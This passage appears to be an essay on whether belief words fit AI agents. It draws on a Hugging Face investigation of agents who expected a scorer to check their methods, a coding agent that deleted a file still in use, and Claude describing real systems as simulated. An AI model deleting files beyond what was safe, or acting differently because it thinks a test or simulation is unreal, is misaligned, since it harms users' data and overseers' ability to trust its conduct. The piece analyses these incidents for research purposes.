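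Another reader wrote that the agents had "confabulated" a scorer of this kind. A third replied that the test's published materials do include such a check, and that an incorrect assumption isn't always a confabulation. The second reader then withdrew the word. This exchange shows a useful way to handle disputes about blame. The readers judged whether the agents' belief was *reasonable* by looking at the information available to the agents, which didn't require examining the model's activations.

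The evidence supports saying, "The agents repeatedly wrote that the scorer would check how they got their answers, and most of what they did fits that claim."

### Should people avoid these words?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. Herbert Terrace, who had led a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, changed his mind in 1979 when he concluded from videotapes that Nim had often been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers studying scheming avoid the same mistakes.

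Their warning about anecdotes only partly applies to the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators had a huge collection of transcripts rather than a few striking episodes, but they relied on AI agents to choose many of the excerpts they read themselves. The warning about theory applies to anyone who writes "it believed" without first deciding what evidence would show that it didn't.

Other critics worry about the vocabulary used to describe AI. *Talking about Large Language Models* warns that a chatbot can create the illusion of a thinking creature. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, adds that mentalistic vocabulary can encourage users to treat generated text as evidence of belief or understanding. It also describes an argument that phrases such as "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate AI systems. Anthropic's retraction shows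 that a developer can make this mistake, since the company had taken Claude's words as sufficient evidence of what Claude believed. But the review notes that the proposed alternatives to this vocabulary introduce other metaphors.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and becoming more so. They mainly challenge the assumptions behind these terms, and they call those assumptions "often useful" but think they may hold research back. One assumption is that language models must reason in natural language. Someone who assumes this about the coding agent might look for its belief only in the sentences it wrote, and miss a pattern of activations that represents the file as unused.

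The critics are right that these words can mislead, but avoiding them can make an agent's behavior harder to predict. "The agent deleted rates.csv after a search returned no results" is hard to fault, but the developer can't tell from it what to expect if she mentions the nightly job. She can if she is told that "the agent took the file to be unused." According to The Decoder, Chalmers argues that AI systems, like people, increasingly act on models of the world and on goals, so beliefs and desires can help us explain and predict what they do, even if the terms seem anthropomorphic.

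Writers who avoid belief words often still rely on the same predictions without stating them. An incident report might state only that the agent had no access to the other server's schedule, and recommend giving it access. Access would help only if the agent would use the schedule to judge whether a file was in use, and wouldn't have deleted rates.csv anyway to save space. Both are assumptions about what the agent would do if it had a different belief. Because they are unstated, readers don't know to check them.

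According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations into agents' motives and would ideally have independent researchers carry them out, or at least review them. Reviewers can judge an investigation properly only if they know how much the company is claiming. In July, Anthropic could have reported that Claude repeatedly described the real systems as simulated, and that nobody had yet tested whether it would have stopped had it recognised them as real. A reviewer would then have known which experiment to ask for.
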